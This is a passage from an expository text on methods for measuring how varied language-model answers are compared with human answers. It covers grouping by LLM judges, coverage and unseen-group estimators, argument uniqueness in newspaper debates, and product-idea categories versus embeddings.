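Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience p, set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer after each one, so later answers count for less. If three answers have qualities of 8, 8 and 6, and the second repeats the first, the score is (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6) / 2.44, or 4.85. If the repeat comes last instead, the score rises to 5.25.

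Llama 3.2 1B had the most groups of any model, but its usefulness score was only 2.81. Gemma 2 2B had fewer groups (5.66) but a higher score (4.63). Much of Llama 3.2 1B's variety evidently came from poor answers.

When asked for a different answer each time, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher on usefulness than the human writers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the added diversity. But the quality scores come from a separate model trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. That model may well score a full explanation higher than a one-word reply, so the quality scores could reflect the form of the answers as much as their content.

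### Asking a language model to sort the whole set

A language model can read all the answers at once and return the groups, instead of judging pairs. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this method in *MemBubble* to study whether a chatbot's memory of a user's preferences narrows its answers. They sampled ten answers per question and gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the question in a single request.

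Tan and colleagues repeat Zhang and colleagues' definition of functional equivalence in their prompt, but add an instruction that matters for long answers. They tell the model to group answers that respond to the question in the same way, regardless of additional explanations or clarifications. They also tell it to ignore differences in wording, detail and caveats, to treat synonyms and translations as the same, and to name each group's core answer. Farquhar and colleagues include the question in their entailment prompt too, but they ask only whether one answer entails the other. A model that follows their prompt strictly should separate "sleep" from "sleep, because I'm tired", while one that follows Tan and colleagues' prompt should group them together.

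To test the method, two people independently grouped 100 sets of ten answers. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which corrects agreement on pairs of answers for chance, much as kappa does for categories. The model agreed slightly less with each person (0.76 and 0.79) than they did with each other (0.84). As in the other two tests, every answer came from a language model.

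Sorting a whole set in one request produces groups that don't overlap, so the researcher doesn't have to resolve conflicting judgments about pairs. The order of the answers could still influence the judge. Ten answers are also far fewer than a typical survey collects, and a researcher with 200 may have to split them into batches and then match the groups across batches. Human and model answers should go into the same requests, in mixed order, because a judge that receives each source separately may draw finer distinctions within a pool of near-identical answers than within a varied one.

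Changing the prompt changes which answers count as repeats, so group counts from different studies are not directly comparable. Without memory, the models Tan and colleagues tested averaged between 2.30 and 3.67 groups per ten answers. Most of these averages are higher than GPT-4o's 2.88 on NoveltyBench, but that doesn't show that newer models are more varied, because Tan and colleagues used a different judge and kept only questions whose answers varied enough in a trial run.

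The instruction to ignore explanations also leaves the judge to decide which part of an answer is the explanation. One question was "Name one musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event." GPT-5.6 Luna answered it ten times under each memory condition, usually naming both a musician and a country, as in "Fela Kuti to represent Nigeria". The judge grouped the answers by musician. The published answers can also be grouped by the country that the musician would represent:

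| Condition | Grouped by musician | Effective number | Grouped by country | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 2.56 | 7, 2, 1 | 2.23 |
| Full conversation history | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 2.97 | 7, 2, 1 | 2.23 |
| MemoryOS, a memory system | 9, 1 | 1.38 | 8, 2 | 1.65 |

When the answers are grouped by musician, they are more varied with the full history than without memory, but when they are grouped by country, the two conditions tie. MemoryOS's answers are the least varied under both groupings, though the gap from the no-memory condition is about half as large by country (0.58) as by musician (1.18). Nine of its ten answers named the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny, whom the user had praised in an earlier conversation, and seven of those nine had him representing France, although he is American.

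## Unequal samples and groups that only one side produces

Ten answers can't fall into more than ten groups, however many different answers a person or model could give. New broad themes stop appearing after a few dozen answers, but new narrow ideas keep appearing as long as the researcher keeps sampling. The number of narrow ideas in a pool therefore depends partly on how many answers the researcher collected.

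Suppose people have 100 equally common ideas, while a model has only 50. A researcher collects 30 human answers and, because model answers are cheap, 200 from the model. If a source has K equally common ideas, n answers from it contain K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ) different ideas on average. That gives about 26 ideas for the people and 49 for the model, so the model appears to have nearly twice as many ideas as the people when it actually has half as many. About 22 of the people's 26 ideas would occur only once, a sign that many others remain unseen. If the researcher instead sorted the answers into five equally common themes, the bias would almost vanish, since even 30 answers would include 4.99 of the five themes on average.

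Small samples also bias entropy downward, because the observed shares leave out unseen groups and overstate the others. McCabe and colleagues consider a source whose second most common group is half as common as the first, its third a third as common, and so on. If it has more than four groups, ten answers will miss at least one group on average. In their tests on real model answers, the entropy of small samples was usually well below an estimate from 100 answers.

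### Equal size and equal coverage

The simplest remedy is to compare pools of equal size. The researcher draws many random sets of 30 from the 200 model answers and averages the results, a method ecologists call rarefaction. In the example, this ranks the two sources correctly, but the people lead by only 26.0 to 22.7 despite having twice as many ideas, because 30 answers cover a larger share of 50 ideas than of 100.

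Ecologists therefore often compare samples at equal coverage. Coverage is the share of all the answers a source would give that belong to groups already in the pool. In the example, 30 human answers have a coverage of about 26%, and only 15 model answers are needed to reach the same coverage.

| Comparison | People's answers | Model's answers | Ideas seen, people | Ideas seen, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
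| All answers | 30 | 200 | 26.0 | 49.1 |
| Equal size | 30 | 30 | 26.0 | 22.7 |
| Equal coverage | 30 | 15 | 26.0 | 13.1 |

Only equal coverage recovers the true ratio of two to one. (The ratio comes out so neatly because all the ideas are equally common.)

A researcher can estimate the coverage of a real pool from its singletons, the answers that are alone in their groups. Let f₁ be the number of singletons in a pool of n answers. If the researcher removed one answer at random, the chance that it had no match among the rest would be f₁/n. The next answer from the same source should start a new group about as often, so the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 1 − f₁/n.

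*What and Whose Knowledge?* uses a refinement by the statistician Anne Chao and the ecologist Lou Jost, which also takes account of f₂, the number of groups seen exactly twice:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

For 100 claims with 30 singletons and 15 pairs, the refined formula gives 0.703 and the simpler one gives 0.700, so the refinement matters little in large samples.

The study compares the range of claims that 27 models make about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about every topic. The researchers split the answers into about 70 million single claims and grouped them with an entailment classifier, using the two-way test. To save computation, they compared each claim with only the six most similar earlier claims, which had contained 98.4% of matches in a trial. They then estimated the coverage of each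 model's pool of claims on each topic and randomly removed claims until every pool matched the lowest coverage for that topic. Pools with equal coverage could still differ in size. Because the pool with the lowest coverage sets the level for the rest, adding one poorly sampled model would lower every other model's score.

The study's baseline is web text rather than answers from human respondents. For each topic, it uses the text of up to 40 web pages from a Google search. The claims on those pages had much lower coverage than the models' claims. The researchers cut the search pool only where its coverage exceeded the models' minimum, and otherwise left it less complete than the models' pools. The search pool still had an average effective number of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The researchers call the search figure a lower bound because a more complete pool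 of web claims would presumably be more varied.

That reasoning assumes the grouping works equally well on both kinds of text. A language model checked some of the ungrouped claims and found that about 14% of them belonged in an existing group. If the classifier misses more paraphrases in web pages, which have many different writers, than in model answers, claims wrongly left ungrouped would inflate the search figure. Web pages are also a poor substitute for a sample of people, because a search engine selects them and some pages from 2026 may contain model text.

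The researchers also measured the same models by the average cosine similarity between embeddings of their whole answers. Search still came out as more varied, but other findings changed. When they grouped claims, most model families had become more varied over time, access to search results increased variety, and larger models were less varied than smaller ones. With embeddings, the effects of search access and model size disappeared, and the trend over time was flat except for two models. The change of method may explain these differences, but so may the change of unit from claims to whole answers.

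### Estimating how many groups remain unseen

Instead of discarding answers to make pools comparable, a researcher can estimate how many groups each source has in total. McCabe and colleagues call this total the semantic alphabet size. They start by dividing the number of observed groups, k, by the Good–Turing coverage:

estimated groups = k / (1 − f₁/n) = kn / (n − f₁)

In the earlier example about the meaning of AI, ten human answers fell into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Two of the four groups are singletons, so the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5 groups. The model's groups of 4, 3 and 3 include no singletons, so its estimate stays at three.

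This formula treats coverage as the share of groups seen, but Good–Turing estimates the share of answers that belong to those groups. The two are equal only when all groups are equally common. In the earlier case, 90% of the answers are the same and 100 rare ones share the remaining 10%. A typical sample of ten has nine copies of the common answer and one rare answer, so the formula estimates 2.2 groups, although the source has 101.

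The formula also breaks down if every answer is a singleton, because it then divides by zero. This is common with fine groupings and small pools. To solve this, McCabe and colleagues calculate a second estimate from the entailment classifier's probabilities, which reflect partial similarity between answers in different groups. Their "hybrid" method uses the larger of the two estimates. If every answer is a singleton, it uses only the second, so it still gives a number, but that number depends entirely on the classifier's probabilities.

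They then used the hybrid estimate to correct the entropy calculated from ten answers, and compared the result with an estimate from 100. The correction helped most on biomedical questions, where it cut the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. The correction considerably reduces the bias of a small sample but doesn't remove it.

Estimating unseen groups also magnifies grouping mistakes. Suppose ten answers express two ideas, five times each. A classifier that wrongly separates one answer from each group produces groups of 4, 4, 1 and 1. The observed count doubles from two to four, and the estimated total rises to five because the two false singletons increase the estimated number of unseen groups. If people word their answers less predictably than a model does, this error would mostly inflate the human estimate.

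Researchers worked on this problem long before language models, in order to estimate how many butterfly species a collector had missed or how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, propose a method that looks at how many groups occur once, twice, three times and so on, and finds the mixture of common and rare groups that best explains this pattern. In one test, they took 60 of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and predicted how many new words would appear in further ones. Their predictions were the closest of the methods they compared, especially when the new text was at least as long as the original sample. But they had supplied an earlier estimate of his total vocabulary, 66,534 words, and a researcher with a new survey question has no such figure. (They also describe a version that estimates the total from the data.)

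The benefit for model answers has been small so far. Ma and Yang used their entropy estimate to flag unreliable answers from four models on three sets of questions. It beat ordinary entropy in 9 of the 12 combinations, but by at most 0.014 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute the small improvement to having few answers per question, a number limited by the resources needed to group answers by meaning.

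### Arguments in newspaper debates

Estimating how many groups each source has doesn't show whether people and models produce the same ones. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines both the number of arguments and the overlap between them. The researchers collected 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in the New York Times series Room for Debate, which ended in 2018. In each debate, several invited writers answered one question, typically in about 350 words. The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, and told them to write as if on the original publication date. They repeated the study with 448 longer human essays from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*.

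A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced each essay to a list of supporting arguments and one sentence stating the main argument. This removes many of the differences in length and style that complicate other comparisons. It could also make an unusual human argument sound more ordinary, although one of the researchers checked the sentences for 30 human essays and found that all of them matched the essays' main arguments.

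The same model then compared every pair of main arguments within a debate and gave each pair one of four labels. The examples here paraphrase invented ones from the model's instructions.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The same position in different words | Adopt a four-day week because a trial kept output steady and cut sick leave; keep the four-day week because a trial showed similar output and fewer health absences |
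| Strong overlap | The same core proposal with different additions | Make scooters park in marked bays and fine offenders; make scooters park in marked bays and publish maps of free ones |
| Weak overlap | The same stance but different central proposals or reasons | Reduce traffic by redesigning the street; reduce traffic by raising parking prices |
| Different | No shared stance | Extend the library's weekend hours; leave them as they are |

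The label "equivalent" means roughly that each answer in a pair entails the other in the context of the question. For their main results, the researchers counted a pair as a match if its label was "equivalent" or "strong overlap".

Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs. Their kappa was 0.61 with all four labels and 0.80 after they merged the labels into match and no match. The model agreed with each researcher on 93% of the two-way decisions, but on only 69% and 63% of the four-way labels. Judging whether a pair matches is therefore much more reliable than choosing among the four labels.

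These matches can form chains too. In a subset of the debates, when argument A matched B and B matched C, A matched C only 64% of the time. Kim and colleagues' main measure, the unique rate, avoids this problem because it uses direct matches and needs no groups. For a pool of N arguments in which argument i has dᵢ matches, the unique rate in samples of m is

U = (1/N) × Σ C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

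where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction gives the chance that a sample containing argument i has none of its matches. Suppose a pool has nine arguments, one argument has a single match, and the sample size is five. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose the other four arguments, and C(7, 4) = 35 of them leave out the match. The argument therefore counts as unique in half of the samples. With two matches, it would be unique in 15 of 70, or about 21%.

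The sample size also affects the unique rate of the whole pool. If two of the nine arguments match each other and the other seven match nothing, the unique rate is 7/9 (78%) for the full pool but averages 8/9 (89%) across samples of five. The formula corrects for unequal pool sizes by comparing pools at equal size, which does not ensure equal coverage.

### The unique rate under a plain prompt

When the models received only the debate question and basic writing instructions, 3.4% of their main arguments were unique, compared with 65.3% of the human ones. In the *Boston Review* forums, the rates were 18.4% for models and 78.6% for humans. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping essential hygiene while giving up the pursuit of total sterility, but only two of the nine human writers did. Of the other seven, one treated hygiene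 as relative to culture and another discussed religious purification.

The 3.4% describes variety across the five models, not within any one of them. Each model wrote as many essays as the debate had human writers, but the researchers chose one representative argument per model and compared those five. In a later part of the study, they chose the most central essay in the model's largest set of equivalent essays. If they did the same here, they compared each model's most typical argument with whatever each human writer happened to argue.

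That choice could change the unique rate a great deal. Suppose five models each make the same argument in three of their five essays, and every other essay makes an argument that appears nowhere else. All five models have the same most typical argument, so the unique rate is zero. If the researcher instead drew one essay at random from each model, about 42% of the arguments would be unique on average. The 3.4% is good evidence that different models share a most typical answer, but it probably understates how varied their essays are as a whole.

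The human writers may also have been unusually varied, because editors who plan a debate probably look for contributors who disagree. Five people chosen at random might repeat each other more often. Memorization of old debates seems less likely to explain the result. The unique rates were 35.6% for models and 84.0% for people in six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, each too recent for at least one of the models to have trained on.

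### More arguments, but different ones

Kim and colleagues also asked each model to write a whole set of essays in a single reply, with positions and arguments as varied as possible. They compared each model's essays with one another, without reducing them to one representative, and used all the essays in each debate.

| Source | Unique main arguments |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek | 62.6% |
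| Human writers | 61.9% |
| Claude | 58.5% |
| MiniMax | 53.2% |
| GPT | 45.0% |

The human rate is lower than the earlier 65.3% because that figure came from samples of at most five. By this measure, Gemini's arguments were clearly more varied than people's, and DeepSeek's were about equally varied. The models had an advantage because they could see their earlier arguments and had instructions to vary them.

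A model can produce more varied arguments without matching many more of the ones people made. Kim and colleagues grouped the human arguments in each debate and counted how many of those groups a model's essays matched at least once. Gemini matched about 55% and Claude 50%, although Gemini's unique rate was far higher. Depending on the model, 40% to 52% of its arguments had no human counterpart in the debate. One such argument, about cleanliness, was that sterility isolates people from each other.

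Together, the five models covered 73.9% of the human groups. They produced 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers had made but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. These percentages imply that about four in five human groups each contained an argument from only one writer. A larger human sample would probably have contained more such arguments, so the share the models cover depends on how many people the editors invited.

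A model asked for variety reached at least half of the human groups, and another set of people might not do better. If 61.9% of human arguments match no other writer in the debate, only about 38% were also made by someone else. The comparison is rough, because it compares a share of arguments with a share of groups and because the editors may have chosen writers who disagreed. Still, it suggests that the models missed many human arguments largely because those arguments were rare even among people.

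The number of groups and the overlap between them are separate results. Suppose five people make arguments A, B, C, D and E, while a model makes A, B, F, G and H. Both pools have an effective number of 5, so a researcher who grouped them separately would see no difference. The researcher would have to group all ten arguments together to see that the model missed three of the human arguments and added three of its own. A comparison should report this overlap beside the spread. If the pools differ in size, it should report the overlap in both directions, because a large pool can contain most of a small pool's groups even when the small pool contains few of the large pool's.

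For 16 debates in which several people and all five models had made the same main argument, Kim and colleagues grouped the people's and models' supporting arguments together, this time linking only equivalent ones.

| Where a supporting argument fell | People | Models, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in its group | 85.5% | 46.6% |
| In a group at least 70% human | 4.2% | 0% |
| In a mixed group | 6.4% | 7.1% |
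| In a group at least 70% from models | 3.9% | 46.3% |

Only about a tenth of the human supporting arguments fell in a group with a model's argument. The models mostly repeated each other. The points that models shared tended to be general, such as appeals to unnamed research, while people more often cited a particular case or proposed a concrete measure. People and models gave similar numbers of supporting arguments per essay, 4.6 and 4.4, so this difference doesn't come from one side making more of them.

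### Stricter and looser matches

Kim and colleagues also calculated unique rates for the supporting arguments using a stricter definition of a match, which accepts only equivalent pairs, and a looser one, which also accepts strongly overlapping pairs.

| Supporting arguments | Looser match | Stricter match |
|---|---|---|
| Unique, people | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Unique, models with the plain prompt | 9.1% | 60.6% |
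| Unique, models asked for variety | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| Overlap between people and models with the plain prompt | 43.8% | 9.7% |

People's arguments are more varied under both definitions. With the plain prompt, the gap between people and models hardly changes in percentage points (31.9 and 34.3), but the ratio of people's unique rate to the models' falls from 4.5 with the looser match to 1.6 with the stricter one. In the longer *Boston Review* essays, people's rate is also higher under both definitions (42.2% against 16.3%, and 89.8% against 56.8%).

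The overlap between people and models is far more sensitive to how strictly arguments are matched. In the same essays, models share nearly half of people's supporting arguments under the looser criterion and a tenth under the stricter one. The stricter figure also depends on the distinction between "equivalent" and "strong overlap", one of the boundaries on which the researchers agreed less well when labeling.

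For main arguments, Kim and colleagues report only the looser match, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 65.3% and 3.4% would remain under the stricter one. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, all five models argued that tech expertise improves government services but threatens democratic oversight. Some also raised concerns about lobbying, and one mentioned a bias toward technological disruption. A strict judge might treat several of these arguments as different, which would raise the models' unique rate. The human rate could rise too, but it is already closer to 100%.

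A much coarser grouping almost eliminates the difference. In the 97 debates with two clear sides, 49.7% of the human essays supported the proposition, 43.1% opposed it and 7.2% took neither side. For models with the plain prompt, the shares were 56.1%, 34.5% and 9.4%. These shares give an effective number of 2.46 for people and 2.49 for models. But the shares combine all the debates, so they could look balanced even if the models all took the same side within each debate, supporting the proposition in some and opposing it in others.

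## Product ideas scored by categories and by embeddings

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas*, scored the same product ideas by category and by embedding, which allows a more direct comparison of grouping methods. They collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and each of 99 simulated participants, which were separate sessions with a model. They use two pairs of ideas to explain why they don't rely on embeddings alone.

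In the first pair, which came from people, one idea was to eat more fruits and vegetables daily and the other was to eat plenty of fruit, especially apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. Their cosine similarity was only 0.37. The second pair, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, came from a model and had a similarity of 0.71. Any similarity threshold that grouped the fruit ideas would therefore also group the two devices. Deng and colleagues suggest that earlier studies based on embeddings may have exaggerated how much more varied people's ideas are than models' ideas.

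The second pair is less clear-cut than the first. Both devices have adjustable weights, built-in sensors and a companion app with workouts, so a reader could reasonably call them the same idea applied to two pieces of equipment. Two chosen examples also can't show how common such errors are. When Terwiesch and colleagues rewrote product ideas in a single style, most of the gap between students and GPT-4 remained.

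### How the categories were made

Deng and colleagues describe each product idea on three dimensions: its context (the area of fitness it addresses), the psychological need it meets and the form of the product. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o sorted the ideas in three steps:

1. It gave every idea a detailed label on each dimension.
2. The detailed labels were too numerous and overlapped, so the researchers had it consolidate them into broader categories that didn't.
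3. It labelled every idea again using only the final categories.

The final list has nine contexts (such as strength, cardio and recovery), nine needs (such as convenience, fun and progress) and ten product forms (such as apps, wearables and consumables). Each idea gets exactly one category on each dimension. For example, a portable dumbbell set for use on vacation counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The 28 categories give 9 × 9 × 10 = 810 possible combinations.

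This scheme would probably put the kettlebell under strength and the jump rope under cardio, but give them the same need and the same form. They would then match on two of the three dimensions, which is closer to the embedding's result than the researchers' example suggests.

GPT-4o also generated the simulated participants' ideas, so it may have labelled ideas in its own phrasing more consistently than ideas in people's phrasing. The researchers' use of a second labelling model is a useful check. The two models' labels agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.704, but two models can make the same mistake where a human coder wouldn't.

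Labelling errors matter more for combinations than for single categories, because a wrong label on any dimension puts an idea in a different combination. Suppose two labellers agree on 75% of the ideas on each dimension, which gives a kappa of about 0.7 if chance agreement is 15%. If their disagreements on the three dimensions are independent, they agree on the whole combination for only 42% of the ideas. Wrong labels can also create combinations that no participant proposed. If a labeller misplaced 5% of 990 ideas, the errors could create up to about 50 false combinations.

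### Three ways to score a set of ideas

The researchers calculated three scores from the labels:

- **Categories covered** is the number of the 28 categories that appear at least once.
- **Combinations covered** is the number of different combinations that appear at least once.
- **Mean distance** is the average number of dimensions, from 0 to 3, on which two ideas differ.

The first two are counts, while mean distance is based on the Simpson index. The chance that two randomly picked ideas differ on a dimension is 1 minus that index, and mean distance is the sum of these chances over the three dimensions.

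In random samples of ten participants, the mean distance was 2.41 for people and 2.04 for GPT-4o without special prompting. Averaged over the dimensions, two human ideas therefore shared a category about 20% of the time, and two model ideas about 32% of the time.

Two ideas can differ on all three dimensions, but a large set can't have a mean distance of 3 because some of its ideas have to share categories. Spreading 100 ideas as evenly as possible over the categories would give a mean distance of only about 2.7, so people's score of 2.41 is about 0.3 below the practical maximum.

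### People against GPT-4o with a plain prompt

Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people on Prolific and excluded those who spent more than 10% of the session on other screens, because they might have been searching the web or using a model. The remaining 99 submitted their ideas one at a time. In each simulated session, GPT-4o also gave one idea at a time and could see its earlier ideas from that session but not from others.

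In the revised paper, people's 990 ideas covered all 28 categories and 208 combinations, while GPT-4o's covered 23 categories and 89 combinations. The first version's totals were almost the same, at 28 and 206 for people and 22 and 88 for the model. The researchers also repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, whose ideas covered only 19 categories and 68 combinations. Terwiesch and colleagues found that more recent models tend to produce more diverse ideas, but that trend evidently doesn't hold for every model, task and measure.

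People cover 22% more categories than GPT-4o and 134% more combinations. The gap in categories is smaller partly because there are only 28 to cover. A set of 100 human ideas already covers about 26 on average, so the other 890 can add only about two more. If the scheme had split some categories more finely, people might have covered many more.

The gap also depends on which ideas go into a pool. These figures for combinations come from the paper's first version:

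| Ideas in the pool | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All ten ideas from one participant | 8.37 | 8.68 |
| First ideas from ten participants | 9.17 | 5.88 |
| All 100 ideas from ten participants | 59.66 | 39.15 |
| All 990 ideas from 99 participants | 206 | 88 |

Within a single session, GPT-4o's ideas are about as varied as one person's, and the small difference in its favour isn't statistically significant. People's ideas are more varied only when several participants' ideas are combined, because separate sessions with the model tend to produce similar ideas.

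Deng and colleagues explain this with two ideas from psychology. One is fixation, in which early ideas limit later ones, and it seems to affect people and the model about equally. The other is knowledge partitioning, in which people know different things and so look for ideas in different places. A model combines what millions of people have written into one set of probabilities that every session draws on.

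Giving each session a different starting idea didn't increase the number of combinations covered. When the researchers supplied a different person's first idea to each session and asked for nine more, the new ideas from ten sessions covered an average of 38.16 combinations, compared with 38.22 without the human ideas.

### Personas and chain-of-thought

The researchers then tried two kinds of prompting. In the first, each session received a persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, drawn at random from a large public collection. In the second, called chain-of-thought, the model listed ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then wrote out the ideas. The researchers also combined the two methods.

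| Source | Categories, 100 ideas | Combinations, 100 ideas | Combinations, 830 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.29 | 59.66 | 197 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 18.45 | 39.15 | 83 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 24.84 | 55.49 | 152 |
| GPT-4o, personas | 24.02 | 56.97 | 193 |
| GPT-4o, both | 26.51 | 65.42 | 248 |

These figures are also from the first version. The last column has 830 ideas because the researchers matched every pool to a group of 83 people who had received similar instructions to list and revise their ideas. The instructions didn't make people's ideas more varied. Samples of 100 of their ideas covered slightly fewer categories than before (25.36) and about as many combinations (59.81).

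Chain-of-thought covers slightly more categories than personas in samples of 100 ideas, but personas cover slightly more combinations. Personas' lead in combinations grows from about 3% in these samples to 27% in the full pools. Personas make separate sessions differ from one another, so new sessions keep adding combinations. Chain-of-thought mostly increases the differences among the ten ideas within each session, so a new session is more likely to repeat what earlier sessions produced.

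Deng and colleagues also tried personas based on 99 fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founders of Fitbit and Peloton. These produced 164 combinations in 990 ideas, fewer than the 210 for the random personas. The researchers suggest that a model may associate famous entrepreneurs with each other, so their names lead it to similar ideas.

In the combined method, GPT-4o wrote all ten ideas in one reply and could revise them as a set, which people could not do in their original task. In another test, the researchers asked the model to revise ideas it had written one at a time with personas. The revised ideas covered 203 combinations in 830 ideas, against 196 for people. In samples of 100 ideas, however, people averaged 59.22 combinations and the model 57.64. Which side appears to lead depends on the sample size, and the differences are small enough that chance may explain them.

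### Where categories and embeddings disagree

In the revised paper, GPT-4o prompted with both personas and chain-of-thought scores higher than people on combinations, 264 to 208. On one of the paper's embedding measures, however, people still score higher, 11.6 to 10.1. Whether prompting made the model more varied than people therefore depends on which measure is used.

Deng and colleagues emphasize that the different measures put the model conditions in a similar order. That agreement supports their advice on prompting, which only requires comparing prompts. The measures disagree about people, which readers have to work out from the tables.

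This has at least two plausible explanations. The model's uniform style may have lowered its embedding score, in which case the categories are the better measure. Alternatively, people's ideas may differ in ways that the categories ignore. The 990 human ideas average almost five per combination of categories, and the scheme counts all the ideas in a combination as the same. For example, a phone app that turns running into a zombie chase and one that awards points for push-ups could both count as cardio or strength apps for fun.

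The researchers could test these explanations by asking readers to compare ideas that share a combination. If readers found more distinct products among the human ideas than among the model's, the categories would be missing some of the variety in the human ideas. Rewriting all the ideas in one style and embedding them again would help test the first explanation.

People don't always score higher than models on embedding measures, either. In a separate analysis, Deng and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each participant's ten ideas and measured the distances between these averages. The mean distance was 0.635 for GPT-4o with random personas and 0.545 for people, although people covered slightly more categories and combinations in samples of the same size. With chain-of-thought alone, the distance was 0.318, half the figure for personas, although the two methods covered almost the same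 number of combinations in samples of 100 ideas.

This analysis measures how much participants differ from each other, but not how much each participant's own ideas vary. Personas increase the first kind of variety but reduce the second. In the first version, each new idea from a persona session added an average of 0.88 new categories, compared with 1.01 under the plain prompt. Embeddings may also reflect details of the persona that the categories leave out. If the retired politician proposes an exercise bike for libraries and a ballet enthusiast's father proposes one for dance studios, the two bikes could share all three categories but have quite different embeddings.

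### A smaller reversal within the categories

The ranking can also change without any embeddings. When the researchers prompted GPT-5.6 Sol for more variety and compared it with people in samples of equal size, the two counts gave different leaders:

| Comparison | People | Model | More varied side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, combinations covered | 208 | 264 | Model |
| GPT-4o, one embedding measure | 11.6 | 10.1 | People |
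| GPT-5.6 Sol, categories covered | 26.34 | 26.05 | People |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, combinations covered | 59.22 | 68.12 | Model |

A pool can cover fewer categories than another but more combinations if it mixes its categories more freely. Suppose three human ideas are a strength machine, a cardio app and a recovery drink. They cover three contexts and three product forms, or six categories, but only three combinations. Suppose a model's ideas are a strength machine, a strength app, a cardio machine and a cardio app. They cover two contexts and two product forms, or four categories, but all four possible combinations of these. As with the grouping rule for entropy, more variety inside the broad groups can outweigh less variety between them.

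People lead Sol by only 0.29 categories, and both are within two categories of the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Sol's lead of 8.90 combinations is much larger relative to the variation between samples. The safest reading is that the two are about level on categories and Sol is ahead on combinations.

The paper's standard errors make small differences look more certain than they are. Deng and colleagues calculated them by drawing 100 random groups of ten participants from each pool and treating the 100 scores as separate observations, but every group came from the same 99 participants. Drawing 10,000 groups would make the standard errors ten times smaller without adding any information about other people or other sessions with the model.

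In the first version, the number of categories covered by ten people had a standard deviation of about 1 across groups. The corrected uncertainty for an average based on 99 people should be roughly a third of that, or 0.3, which is as large as the difference between people and Sol. The problem hardly affects the main comparison with GPT-4o's plain prompt, where the gap is more than seven categories.

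### How large the gap is

Counts of categories and distances between embeddings have different units, so the revised paper also reports standardized gaps, which divide the difference between two averages by the typical variation in the scores. The standardized gap between people and GPT-4o with the plain prompt ranges from 5.03 to 6.82 on the category measures, and is 4.59 and 16.40 on the two embedding measures.

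One of these embedding measures counts unique concepts and comes from a 2025 brainstorming study by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch. In one of the study's tasks, described in the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Among participants who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas had overlapping concepts.

The standardized gaps only partly support the claim that embeddings exaggerate the difference between people and models. One embedding measure gives a much larger gap than any category measure, but the other gives a smaller one. The two embedding gaps therefore differ more from each other than the smaller one differs from the category gaps.

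The paper's appendix does not identify any of these figures as the true gap, because there is no independent record of how varied the ideas are. A set of ideas could reasonably be called "more varied" if it covers more combinations, has fewer ideas in the most common categories, or has ideas that lie farther apart in an embedding. Dividing each difference by its own variation removes the units, but the measures still describe different properties.

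A standardized gap also depends on sample size. In the first version's figures for combinations, the difference between people and GPT-4o is 59.66 − 39.15 = 20.51, and the standard deviation between groups of ten participants is about 4, so the standardized gap is about 5.1. For mean distance, using groups of 40 instead of ten would roughly halve the variation between groups, because larger groups give steadier averages, while leaving the difference between people and the model almost unchanged. The standardized gap would about double, even though the ideas and their categories were the same.

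## The dispute over how many metaphors for time models produce

Researchers can disagree about how varied a set of answers is even when every answer comes from a model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. They wrote that the 1,250 answers "form just two primary clusters". The larger cluster centred on "time is a river" and the smaller on variations of "time is a weaver".

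Jiang and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, saw the two clusters on a chart and did not count the metaphors. They embedded every answer, used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and plotted the answers along the first two directions. They acknowledged that the river and weaver pattern might oversimplify the answers, but the claim spread without that warning. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only two dominant clusters had emerged.

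The metaphors were one example of a broader similarity among model answers. Jiang and colleagues gave the models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. In 79% of model-request combinations, the model's 50 answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a social media page about success.

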